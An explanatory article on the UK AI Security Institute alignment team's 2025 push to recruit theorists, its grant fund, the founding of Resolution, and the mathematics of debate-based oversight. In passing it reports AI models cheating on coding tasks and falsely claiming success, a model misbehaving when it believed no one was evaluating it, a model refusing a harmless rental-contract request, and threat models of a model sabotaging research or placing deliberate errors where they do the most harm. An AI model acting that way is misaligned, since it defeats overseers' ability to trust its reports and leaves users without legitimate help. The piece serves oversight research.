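# The UK AI Security Institute alignment team's call for theorists

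## What did the team ask for, and what became of the call?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. The government launched it at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its staff test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, study ways to make them safer and advise policymakers. Its alignment team spent much of 2025 trying to draw complexity theorists, game theorists, learning theorists and economists into alignment research, including people who had never worked on AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who became AISI's chief scientist, led the team's research. He had previously worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind.

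Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend, including when people cannot check the work. Companies train today's models partly by having people, or models standing in for them, score the answers. This works as long as the scorer can tell a good answer from a bad one. The team worries most about superintelligence, an AI system well beyond human ability across most intellectual tasks, because an unaided person could not score its answers reliably.

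Scalable oversight refers to methods of rewarding an AI correctly on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, usually with help from other AIs. The team's main example is debate, which Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue before a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. The designers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, so that honesty is the winning strategy. In game theory terms, they want honesty to be an equilibrium, meaning that neither AI can do better by changing its strategy alone. Whether a given set of debate rules has such an equilibrium is a mathematical question, which is one reason the team sought mathematicians.

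### The call in 2025

The team's plan first appeared in March 2025, in UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. AISI already had people working on AI control, safeguards that hold even when a model tries to get round them. It expected those safeguards to fail once models became too capable for human auditors to keep up with, and it wanted alignment research for systems beyond that point. The alignment team would split alignment into smaller problems, map them, and pay outside researchers to work on them. At the end of the piece, AISI advertised for research scientists and engineers but did not mention theorists.

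UK AISI called for theorists two months later, when it published a fuller research agenda. The agenda centred on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. The team proposed to sketch a safety case for a promising alignment method long before anyone could complete it, and to see which steps lacked support. It expected many of the gaps to be well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science, which specialists could work on without learning the whole of alignment. The team estimated that the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists, since most of the problems did not depend on progress elsewhere. The agenda ended with an invitation to complexity theorists (who study how much computation a problem requires), game theorists, machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists, and people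 who could build datasets or run experiments on human subjects. The team wanted proofs about what training would produce, which it called asymptotic guarantees, and experiments to go with them.

At the end of May AISI advertised for someone to run the group. UK AISI's *Research Manager* (2025) describes a job managing "complexity theorists, game theorists, learning theorists and ML research scientists" and finding more of them, "often world-leading experts in their domain". The manager would also recommend grants and supervise the research they funded. AISI offered between £105,000 and £145,000 a year, depending on seniority. At the top of that range, the pay consisted of a civil service salary of £68,770 and a larger special allowance for technical staff.

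At around the same time as AISI, Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, was using a grant from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy to recruit doctoral students and postdocs. He also shared, in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, an advertisement from the Alignment Research Center, a theory-oriented nonprofit in Berkeley that wanted visiting researchers with a background in computer science theory or machine learning.

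In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of £15 million. The UK government promised grants of up to £1 million each and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AISI deliberately chose topics that it thought AI safety researchers underrated. Its *Our priority research areas* sorts them by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advises readers to go straight to their own field.

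The following month Irving posted the appeal on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, invited them to apply to attend an invite-only meeting in London at the end of October. He thought they could help verify the software on which AI safety depends and put mathematical results about safety into a form that a machine can check. The only reply in the thread was "Curious. Why complexity theory?" Irving answered with links to the fund's research agenda.

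### Why outsiders, and does the precedent hold?

Irving gave a longer answer in his keynote at the conference, which Edmund Lau later wrote up with him and other AISI colleagues as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. They estimated that only a few thousand person-years had gone into alignment so far, about what a company with a thousand researchers does in a few years, and that most of that work had gone into a handful of approaches. They argued that because so few people have tried so few approaches, a new one has a better chance of changing the field than it would in a mature field.

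Lau and colleagues took their precedents from theoretical computer science. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate in secret and rests on a few ideas, chiefly that some mathematical operations are easy to carry out but very hard to reverse. The PCP theorem showed that anyone can rewrite a long proof so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will probably catch any error. In both cases, a task that had looked hopeless became manageable. The team would also welcome the opposite outcome, a demonstration that some popular approach to alignment cannot work.

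The groundwork for both ideas was already in place, though. When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography in 1976, anyone could state the problem of how two people who have never met can agree on a secret over a line that others can tap. Complexity theorists had already defined what makes a computation feasible. Number theory supplied operations that seemed easy to do but hard to reverse, and anybody could test a proposed scheme by trying to break it. The groundwork for the PCP theorem of 1992 took even longer. Theorists had worked with an exact definition of an efficiently checkable proof since the early 1970s, and the theorem capped several years of results on interactive proofs.

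Alignment has some of this preparation. For a particular form of debate, a theorist can write down the players, the computing power of each and the judge's rule, and then try to prove that the honest strategy wins. Alignment as a whole has not been defined this precisely. Lau and colleagues concede that its core concepts are fuzzy, and they do not know what kind of problem it is. It may be a security problem, in which a capable system finds and exploits every gap between what its makers specified and what they meant. Or it may be closer to navigation, in which a system that starts near enough to good behaviour gets there with further training. Cryptographers know from the outset that there is an attacker, and they can test their work safely because breaking a trial cipher harms nobody. Alignment researchers cannot experiment on a superintelligence until one exists, and doing so then could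 be dangerous.

The history of cryptography does support the team's case in one respect. Much of Diffie and Hellman's contribution was a definition. They described what a public-key cipher should do before they had one, and other researchers devised the RSA cipher the following year. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, now on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and Silvio Micali defined what it should mean for such a cipher to be secure. So a field's most important idea can come before its definitions are settled, and may itself be a definition.

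Aaronson claimed less for theory. When a reader asked whether a theory of alignment could make progress while deep learning remained largely a black box to theorists, he replied that theory could be useful in several areas, even if it played a smaller part than experiment, and that its record in cryptography and elsewhere made it worth trying. That is about as much as the analogy supports, since it gives a reason to fund many attempts but no way to tell how likely any of them is to succeed.

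### What the fund paid for

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants in February 2026, about one for every thirteen applications. By then, new backers had added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, bringing the fund to £27 million, or an average of £450,000 a project. Former members of the team have since put the fund at £30 million, but the figure on AISI's own pages is still "over £27 million".

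The winners came from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information shape what people do, and they and their colleagues are applying the tools of that research to AI systems. Part of their project concerns memory, because a designer can deliberately make an AI forget, which allows ways of shaping its behaviour that are not possible with people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Current algorithms produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford group's alternative follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test whether it stays predictable at a useful scale and whether that predictability helps to steer training.

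Other grants went to both more abstract and more practical work. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Ben Van Roy to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous, misaligned system. It also describes one led by John Duchi on what data an AI needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. The ELLIS Institute (2026) won two years of support for five researchers to study whether models can detect when someone is testing them. The call reached established scholars outside AI safety, but the fund never supported theory alone. A two-year grant awarded in early 2026 runs until 2028, so it is too soon to judge most of the work.

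### Irving's departure and the founding of Resolution

When the UK government announced the grants in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it promised a second round for the summer of 2026. That round did not open. By August the fund's home page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, carried a notice that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

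In May 2026 the team's leader, Irving, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He called AISI his favourite job to date, and said that he would stay on as an adviser and that he was starting a nonprofit for alignment research. The nonprofit appeared in June as Sequent and soon became Resolution. Its founders included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team, and other members of the team also joined. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory (a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn) to alignment. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

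It is unclear how many people remain on AISI's alignment team. In late November 2026, the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed only one job, for an IT engineer.

Resolution, on the other hand, is hiring. It has a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The full amount is roughly four times what the Alignment Project spread across 60 projects, and most of it will go to one organisation that plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

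### From recruiting theorists to automating theory

The money also has a different purpose. Irving told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on careers and global problems, that the AISI team had bet on building up a field of researchers, whereas Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". He still wants people, but wants to give them very large amounts of AI labour.

He starts with theory because a proof is either right or wrong. AI developers can train models intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and models have improved fastest on those tasks. An organisation that turns alignment questions into theorems can use that strength, while one that relies on experiments has to interpret every result. Resolution makes the same case with the rule of thumb that a proof is worth a thousand experiments. It also plans to run theory and experiment side by side, so each can expose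 false progress in the other.

This changes the meaning of the 2025 call. The team had told outsiders that its problems were well defined, separable, and understandable without the full picture of alignment. Those are good reasons for a busy mathematician to take one on, but they also describe the work that AI does best. At its launch, Resolution cited the example of AI having just disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. If a model can do that, a department of theorists may not be the fastest way to prove a list of well-posed lemmas.

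Irving answers that somebody has to pose the questions. Erdős stated the unit distance question exactly in 1946, decades before any machine settled it, but alignment has few questions like that. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said the human part of the work is finding definitions, while software expands conjectures, proves them or finds counterexamples. He would like a definition of a superintelligence that is simply very fast and has very good hunches, precise enough to prove theorems about. He would also like a toy version of modern training, in which a model learns from human text, generates new data, learns from that, and repeats. If this toy version reproduced the odd behaviour that researchers see in real systems, theorists could use it to compare training methods on paper. He suspects that the right definitions may need little advanced mathematics, in which case a talented newcomer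 could make progress within a year. He has no proof of that, and the same hope lay behind the original call.

Irving also co-wrote the most detailed warning against relying on automated research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do the safety research on the next generation of AI, which then does the research on the generation after it. The paper argues that even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, the plan could end in a confident verdict that a dangerous system is safe.

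Their argument depends on the difference between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have a clear standard of success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, and alignment research involves many such tasks. Researchers cannot release a powerful system to find out whether it will do harm, so they study stand-ins such as honesty tests or weaker models, and someone has to judge what the results imply for the real system. Agents that learn from human approval will make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers notice but keep making the ones they miss, some of which may look nothing like human mistakes.

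Errors can also arise when every individual study is sound. Suppose an AI produces ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is safe. If all ten rest on the same unexamined assumption about how models behave, they are worth much less than ten independent pieces of evidence, and a reader who counts them separately will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues expect such hidden connections to be more common in AI-written research than in human research, because copies of one model share weights and training data. Later work exposes this kind of mistake in most sciences, but in alignment research the first sign of it could be the release of a misaligned system.

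The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such failures are currently easy to catch. The figures establish that models pass off bad work as good under pressure, but not that undetected errors are already accumulating in alignment research.

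Theory avoids part of the problem because a machine can check a proof, though not whether the definition of "honest" in the theorem matches what anyone meant by the word, or whether the assumptions hold for a real training run. Those are fuzzy judgements, and they become more important as the number of correct theorems grows. Resolution acknowledges this. It calls its own theories and proofs toy versions, cites the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, and says it is not confident that automation will work in time.

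Human theorists are therefore still in demand, but the demand has narrowed. Resolution wants experienced researchers with good judgement about which problems matter. It does not plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring, and it admits that this may leave fewer openings for people early in their careers. Irving does not assume that the human advantage is permanent. He expects models to get better at fuzzy work too, perhaps within two or three years, and he said that the creativity needed to find definitions might eventually come from machines.

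## Why does the team want guarantees as well as experiments?

AISI wanted theorists to provide asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a stated requirement if it gets enough resources, such as good human data, training time and model capacity. Usually the requirement is that the trained system be wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, written ε (epsilon). In mathematics, "asymptotic" describes what happens as a quantity grows without limit. Such a theorem need not include a figure for how much is enough, so it can be true and still require more data or computing power than anyone has.

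The team chose honesty as its first requirement. UK AISI reasoned that people could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, while a deceptive one could hide what its overseers most need to know. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general.

Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, placed this kind of guarantee between two alternatives. One is to rely on experiments alone, by running a model on test questions and looking for bad behaviour, but nobody can write a test for every situation in advance. The other is full verification, a proof that a particular model obeys its specification on every possible input, for example that it never writes code with a hidden back door. Pfau called this the best one could hope for, but thought it too hard. The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also expect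 formal methods to struggle with large neural networks, because people have long questioned how practical these methods are for much simpler software.

As a compromise, the team wants to prove something about the training process instead of the finished model. For debate, theorists would prove that any pair of debaters at equilibrium gives honest answers, and experimenters would look for evidence that training had reached an equilibrium.

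### Why test results may not carry over

The companies plan to have models help supervise the training of other models once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, so the models' judgement will shape what they learn. Training may improve that judgement if it is good enough to begin with, but may make it worse if it is slightly off. All the data so far come from models that people can still largely supervise, and Irving does not trust those data to predict which will happen.

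Irving told 80,000 Hours that Go programs already show the problem. A program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns whatever beats that opponent, including bad moves the opponent fails to punish, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, said that playing too many weak opponents had the same effect on him. When a company trains a language model, the scorer is like the weak opponent. The model learns to earn high scores, and once it can exploit the scorer's mistakes, a high score no longer means the answer is good.

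Irving expects developers to notice most mistakes in building capable models, because a weak model is no use to anyone. He recalled that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at times looked superhuman in games against itself, then lost to a human, which exposed a fault that its developers fixed. A mistake in alignment could instead produce a strong model that does irreversible harm. If developers failed at each task 20% of the time, a capability failure would set them back one generation of models, but an alignment failure might leave them no chance to try again.

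Researchers therefore need a way to study such systems before they exist. AI companies mostly experiment on their most advanced models. Researchers can also design a small experiment that reproduces an obstacle they expect later. Theorists can describe a superhuman system mathematically, making it as capable as they like, and ask whether a training method would work on it. Experiments on current models, for example, cannot show how a long debate between far more capable AIs would go, because current models lose accuracy after a few rounds of adversarial argument, while people can argue for hours. A theorist can assume that the debaters are good enough.

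Theory can also make experiments more useful. A proof that a method works on superhuman tasks rests on assumptions, some of which researchers may be able to test on current systems. One recent form of debate assumes stability, meaning small errors in the parts of an argument do not overturn its conclusion. UK AISI proposed measuring stability with current models and human volunteers. Without such a proof, researchers have to try a method on tasks people can check and hope the result carries over to superhuman tasks, though the tasks people can check may be unusually easy cases for alignment.

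### The four claims in the debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out where a guarantee would fit in a complete argument for safety. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, does what would take a person a week or two, and sends out a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. They focus most on the danger of sabotage, such as faked results. The company has used debate to train the agent to be honest, which here means giving correct answers. To argue that the agent is safe, the company would have to defend four claims.

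The first claim is that training taught the agent to play the debate game well, or more exactly, brought the debaters close to an equilibrium. Complexity theorists would have to prove that good enough debaters can exist with realistic amounts of computing power. Machine-learning researchers would check that further training no longer helped much. That would not be enough, because the debaters might have settled into mediocre play, or might be avoiding winning arguments on purpose so that training never reinforces them. Learning theorists and researchers who study the inside of models would need to rule this out. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap.

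Next, the company must show that the game rewards correct answers. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the company would compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about each branch. This procedure would be far too large to run. Complexity theorists and game theorists would have to prove that skilled debaters who follow a single branch reach nearly the same answers, much as one game of Go gives evidence of who the better player is. Even the full procedure would depend on its judges, whose random mistakes should average out over training but whose shared biases will not. The company would therefore also need cognitive scientists to identify the mistakes people make consistently.

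The agent's behaviour must then hold up in deployment. Its real tasks will differ from those in training, and it may have behaved well only because it detected that it was being trained. The proposed remedy is to keep training it throughout deployment. The company continues to use debates to score everything the agent does, and updates it at short intervals. This relies on online learning, a branch of learning theory that puts limits on how much a system can lose while it is still learning. The error rate may rise a little after deployment, but it has to stay below a fixed level.

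Finally, the sketch requires a low-stakes setting, where being right most of the time is enough. The most harm one decision can cause, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next update, must be small compared with everything at stake. Security specialists would estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage requires, and a probability calculation would show whether the agent could take that many in one run. The company would also hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passed them all. This argument fails where a single error could be disastrous. Continued training fails there too, because it corrects a mistake only after it has happened.

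Buhl and colleagues say the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques. They would also want other evidence, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave and studies of its internal workings. If the kinds of evidence are independent, a safety case can be fairly good even when each kind has flaws.

### How much harm can a small error rate allow?

Suppose a guarantee allows one wrong answer in a thousand (ε = 0.001), and the system gives a million answers, 100 of them critical. It can then make 1,000 errors. If the errors fall at random, the expected number of critical errors is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and there is roughly a 90% chance that all 100 critical answers are right. If the system can choose which answers to get wrong, it can get all 100 critical answers wrong and still meet the guarantee, with 900 errors to spare.

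Making the guarantee ten times stricter would not solve this. At ε = 0.0001 the system can still make 100 errors in a million answers, exactly enough to get every critical answer wrong. To rule out even one deliberate error, ε would have to be below one in a million.

Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, whereas standard learning theory treats errors as random. They then ask whether the agent makes enough errors to carry out sabotage. If it takes 10,000 actions in a run, again with ε = 0.001, about 10 of them will be bad. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the agent cannot manage it in one run, but it could in five if it could coordinate across them. The company resets the data centre between runs to prevent this.

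Errors are likely to be chosen if alignment is closer to a security problem, and random if it is closer to navigation. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Lau, Irving and their colleagues named these two extremes Adversaria and Basinland. They borrowed the idea of naming possible worlds from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on which unproved assumptions about computation are true.

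In Adversaria the system is in effect an opponent, so the 1,000 errors may occur wherever they do the most damage. Partial solutions are dangerous there because they create false confidence. Basinland is named after basins of attraction, which are regions of behaviour that a system settles into if it starts nearby. Errors there are more like accidents, and several partial solutions can combine into one that works.

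How companies train and deploy their systems may help determine which picture is closer to the truth, and it is possible to be in Basinland without knowing it. The error rate alone cannot show that a system is not choosing its errors, so a company that wants to count on 0.1 critical errors instead of 100 needs other evidence. Buhl and colleagues suggest, as a hope, that human judges may catch the worst errors most reliably and leave only minor ones.

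### Can theory help with real systems?

AI companies have good reason to trust experiments, which have driven most of the progress in machine learning. Irving accepts this, but he has disagreed about how far to trust them since 2018 or 2019, when he and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, both worked at OpenAI. By Irving's account, Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then made it larger, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving expected a sharp change somewhere around human level, and did not trust results from models below that level.

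Amodei has been more guarded in print. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he wrote that years of working with messy AI systems had made him "somewhat skeptical of this overly theoretical mode of thinking". He was criticising the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, not proofs about training methods, but his reason applies to both: he finds that neat accounts of how AI will behave often turn out to be wrong. A theorem about idealised debaters is unlikely to have predicted the problem that arose in one Anthropic experiment, or its solution. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where it could. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments.

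Amodei also reported that training a model's character and identity "generalizes well" to new situations. He added that nobody can be sure of this, and that hidden faults are especially likely to appear as AI systems become more powerful than people. Irving worries about the same transition, so the two differ less in practice than the old argument suggests. For situations that nobody can test, Amodei hopes to work out what a model would do by looking inside it. Irving wants that too, but also wants a mathematical account of where training leads.

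Irving's examples of behaviour failing to carry over vary in how well they support his concern. Around 2022, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but after its developers trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. This was a clear failure, but Sparrow was much weaker than today's models. More recently, Claude Fable refused to help Irving with a rental contract because it seemed to suspect a cyberattack, which shows poor judgement but not bad values. Irving grants that better models may generalise better but objects to relying on that.

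Amodei himself gives a stronger reason for doubting experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internals to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it. Good test results may therefore be misleading even for models that people can still supervise.

Theory also has a serious weakness, because its assumptions do not hold for real neural networks. Resolution concedes that asymptotic guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and it does not aim to prove any for them. One reason, according to Pfau, is that the standard proofs that training will find the best solution cover convex problems. A convex problem is like a landscape with a single valley, where walking downhill always leads to the lowest point, but a neural network's landscape has many valleys.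 Resolution plans to assume that training behaves in a certain way, prove what follows, and then try to bring real training closer to the assumption.

*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* defends such simplifications by comparing them to the physicist's spherical cow, a deliberately wrong model that isolates one feature of a complicated thing. It argues that a key obstacle in theory must also be present somewhere in real training, but this is too strong as a general rule. Many problems that are very hard in the worst case, including training neural networks, turn out to be manageable in practice, so a theoretical obstacle is better treated as something to test for. Experiments can also reveal obstacles before theory does. The best-known obstacle to debate, false arguments whose flaw neither side can find, first appeared in experiments with people, and theorists modelled it afterwards.

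Safety engineers object to the form of the argument. British nuclear regulators formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have taken the name without enough of the method. Their criticism covers alignment safety cases in general, including the debate sketch, which they list but do not examine separately. In their view, researchers too often wait until a model is finished and then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its hazards at every stage of design, not because it stayed in the air during tests. Engineers also keep a safety case up to date until the system is taken out of service.

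This criticism does not fully apply to the debate sketch, because much of its argument concerns how the company trains the agent, both before and after release. The engineers and the theorists agree on this point. Resolution makes a similar complaint about AI companies, whose methods it calls "essentially reactive". But Buhl and colleagues start from a model that a company has already built on a large body of text, and they work through only one danger in detail. A proof about debate cannot settle an engineer's other questions, such as what went into that text, who can stop the project, and whether the company should have built the model at all.

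## What are complexity theorists asked to prove?

The debate safety case needs a proof that the game rewards correct answers, which is mainly a job for complexity theorists. Since the 1980s they have studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a strong prover it has no reason to trust. A good protocol is complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning a dishonest prover almost always fails to convince the verifier of a false one. Scalable oversight is a similar problem, with an AI as the prover and a person as the verifier.

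The classical theorems do not apply directly because they need a full mathematical description of the computation behind a claim, and nobody can describe human judgement that way. Theorists instead treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query without seeing how it works. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the most famous theorem about a single prover fails once the computation involves an oracle, but a version with two opposing provers still holds.

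That version is debate. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved in 2018 that a judge with modest computing power can use debate to settle any question a computer could answer with modest memory, however long the computer took. One AI breaks its argument into parts, its opponent attacks one, and the first AI breaks that part down further, until the judge has only one small claim to decide. The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always work out which part to attack.

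### Obfuscated arguments

In late 2019 a group at OpenAI, including Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and Irving, tested whether honesty wins when the debaters are people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers before a judge who did not. One of them always defended the right answer. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The group wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

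The first debates used free text and did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The group then focused each round on one disputed claim, but dishonest debaters exploited vague wording by deciding later what they had meant. To prevent this, the group added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. Because people cannot be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could stand in for a human debater.

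The next fault had no such remedy. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the mistake. The debater picks a plausible supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the main answer is false, then defends that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. As far as the researchers could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying.

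A simpler example uses a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime. The dishonest one still argues that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. One of those claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without making progress on finding the factors, and the RSA cipher relies on that problem being hard.

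Suppose that a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw that neither debater can find. The opponent's best option is to send the judge to a random step, which exposes the flaw 0.1% of the time. It would take about 700 debates to have an even chance of catching it once. Barnes and Christiano stopped adjusting the rules at this problem because 999 of the 1,000 steps are correct, so the argument looks almost the same to the judge as an honest one. Banning long, delicate arguments would also stop honest experts, who sometimes need them.

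These experiments show that skilled debaters can construct such arguments, but not how often they would arise. The researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. In 2025, UK AISI still listed it as an open experimental question whether obfuscated arguments appear in debates between AIs.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided the problem by making the debater write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with realistic computing power can then win, and the judge still checks very little. They also formalised one of their theorems in Lean. But an AI that writes code would have to document why every piece of it works, and debate was attractive because the AI could explain only the piece its opponent challenged.

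### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to breaking arguments down but gave the opponent an easier job. It no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns more the closer this is to its own answer.
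2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it. It also bets on whether the estimator's last probability was too high or too low, or declines to bet.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the claim above them. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure, the prover gains or loses in proportion to the gap, depending on its bet.
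4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
5. A person judges the last, simplest claim, and the prover's final bet pays out according to how far the estimator was from that judgement.

In the bets, whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

For simplicity, this example puts all the steps of the 1,000-step argument in a single round. The estimator can determine that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. It gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true and also reports that exactly one is false. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 3. If the prover sends a random step to the judge and bets that the estimate was too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of zero. It could gain on average only if it had information about the flaw's location that the estimator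 lacked.

But a dishonest estimator can use the same figures against an argument whose 1,000 steps are all true. It can claim that the conclusion is false and lose only 0.001 when the judge finds the chosen step correct. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, one that the estimator cannot reject without being badly wrong about some part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε.

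For the 1,000-step chain, ρ is 1,000. Suppose instead that a claim depends on most studies finding a drug effective, and two-thirds do. Overturning that majority would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. An estimator that rejected the conclusion would have to be wrong about the favourable studies by 25 percentage points on average, so an honest prover would have something to win.

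Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover with a stable argument, and the ability to answer every subquestion in it, can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, however powerful the estimator is. Here d is the number of levels in the breakdown. They also prove that for any prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, that limits the prover's average earnings to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, so lying reduces what the prover can earn. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it, the prover answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly.

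The equilibrium theorem requires stable, answerable arguments on all but a tiny fraction, ε/ρ^(d+1), of the questions. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 0.01, it shows that the prover is right more than 95% of the time if the conditions fail on no more than about two questions in a million. The estimator's extra computing power includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing one uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the proof doesn't settle whether training would find one.

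When an argument is unstable, the protocol errs on the side of safety, since a true claim may lose but making a false one still brings no advantage. This depends on how stability is defined. The first version of the paper used the wrong definition, which made its main theorem incorrect. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and joined the July 2026 revision as co-authors. The grant that Aaronson used to recruit young theorists funded Li, so the recruitment contributed directly to the correction.

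### Does the prover need accurate probabilities?

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the fund's list of problems in this field, predates the correction. One problem on the list concerns the honest prover, which wins by finding the subclaim on which the estimator is most wrong and betting in the right direction. This is easy for a prover that is certain of every answer, but one that can only place a claim's probability between 80% and 95% cannot tell whether an estimate of 88% is too high or too low. The team asked whether the theorem could hold for less accurate provers.

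*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol that doesn't need these estimates. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true. Its opponent calculates how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. If they could overturn it too easily, the prover loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with more important ones more likely to be chosen, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

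In the drug example, if the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the supposedly favourable studies must be misreported, so a randomly chosen study has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being misreported. Over five levels, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates would give a 99% chance of catching one. By comparison, checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgements if each claim rested on 99 others.

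The opponent does not need to know which subclaim is false. Honest play is best for each side whatever the other does. The guarantee covers every question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. But the prover must still know the correct answers to its own subclaims, so the new protocol does not help a prover that is unsure of them.

### Can debate do without stability?

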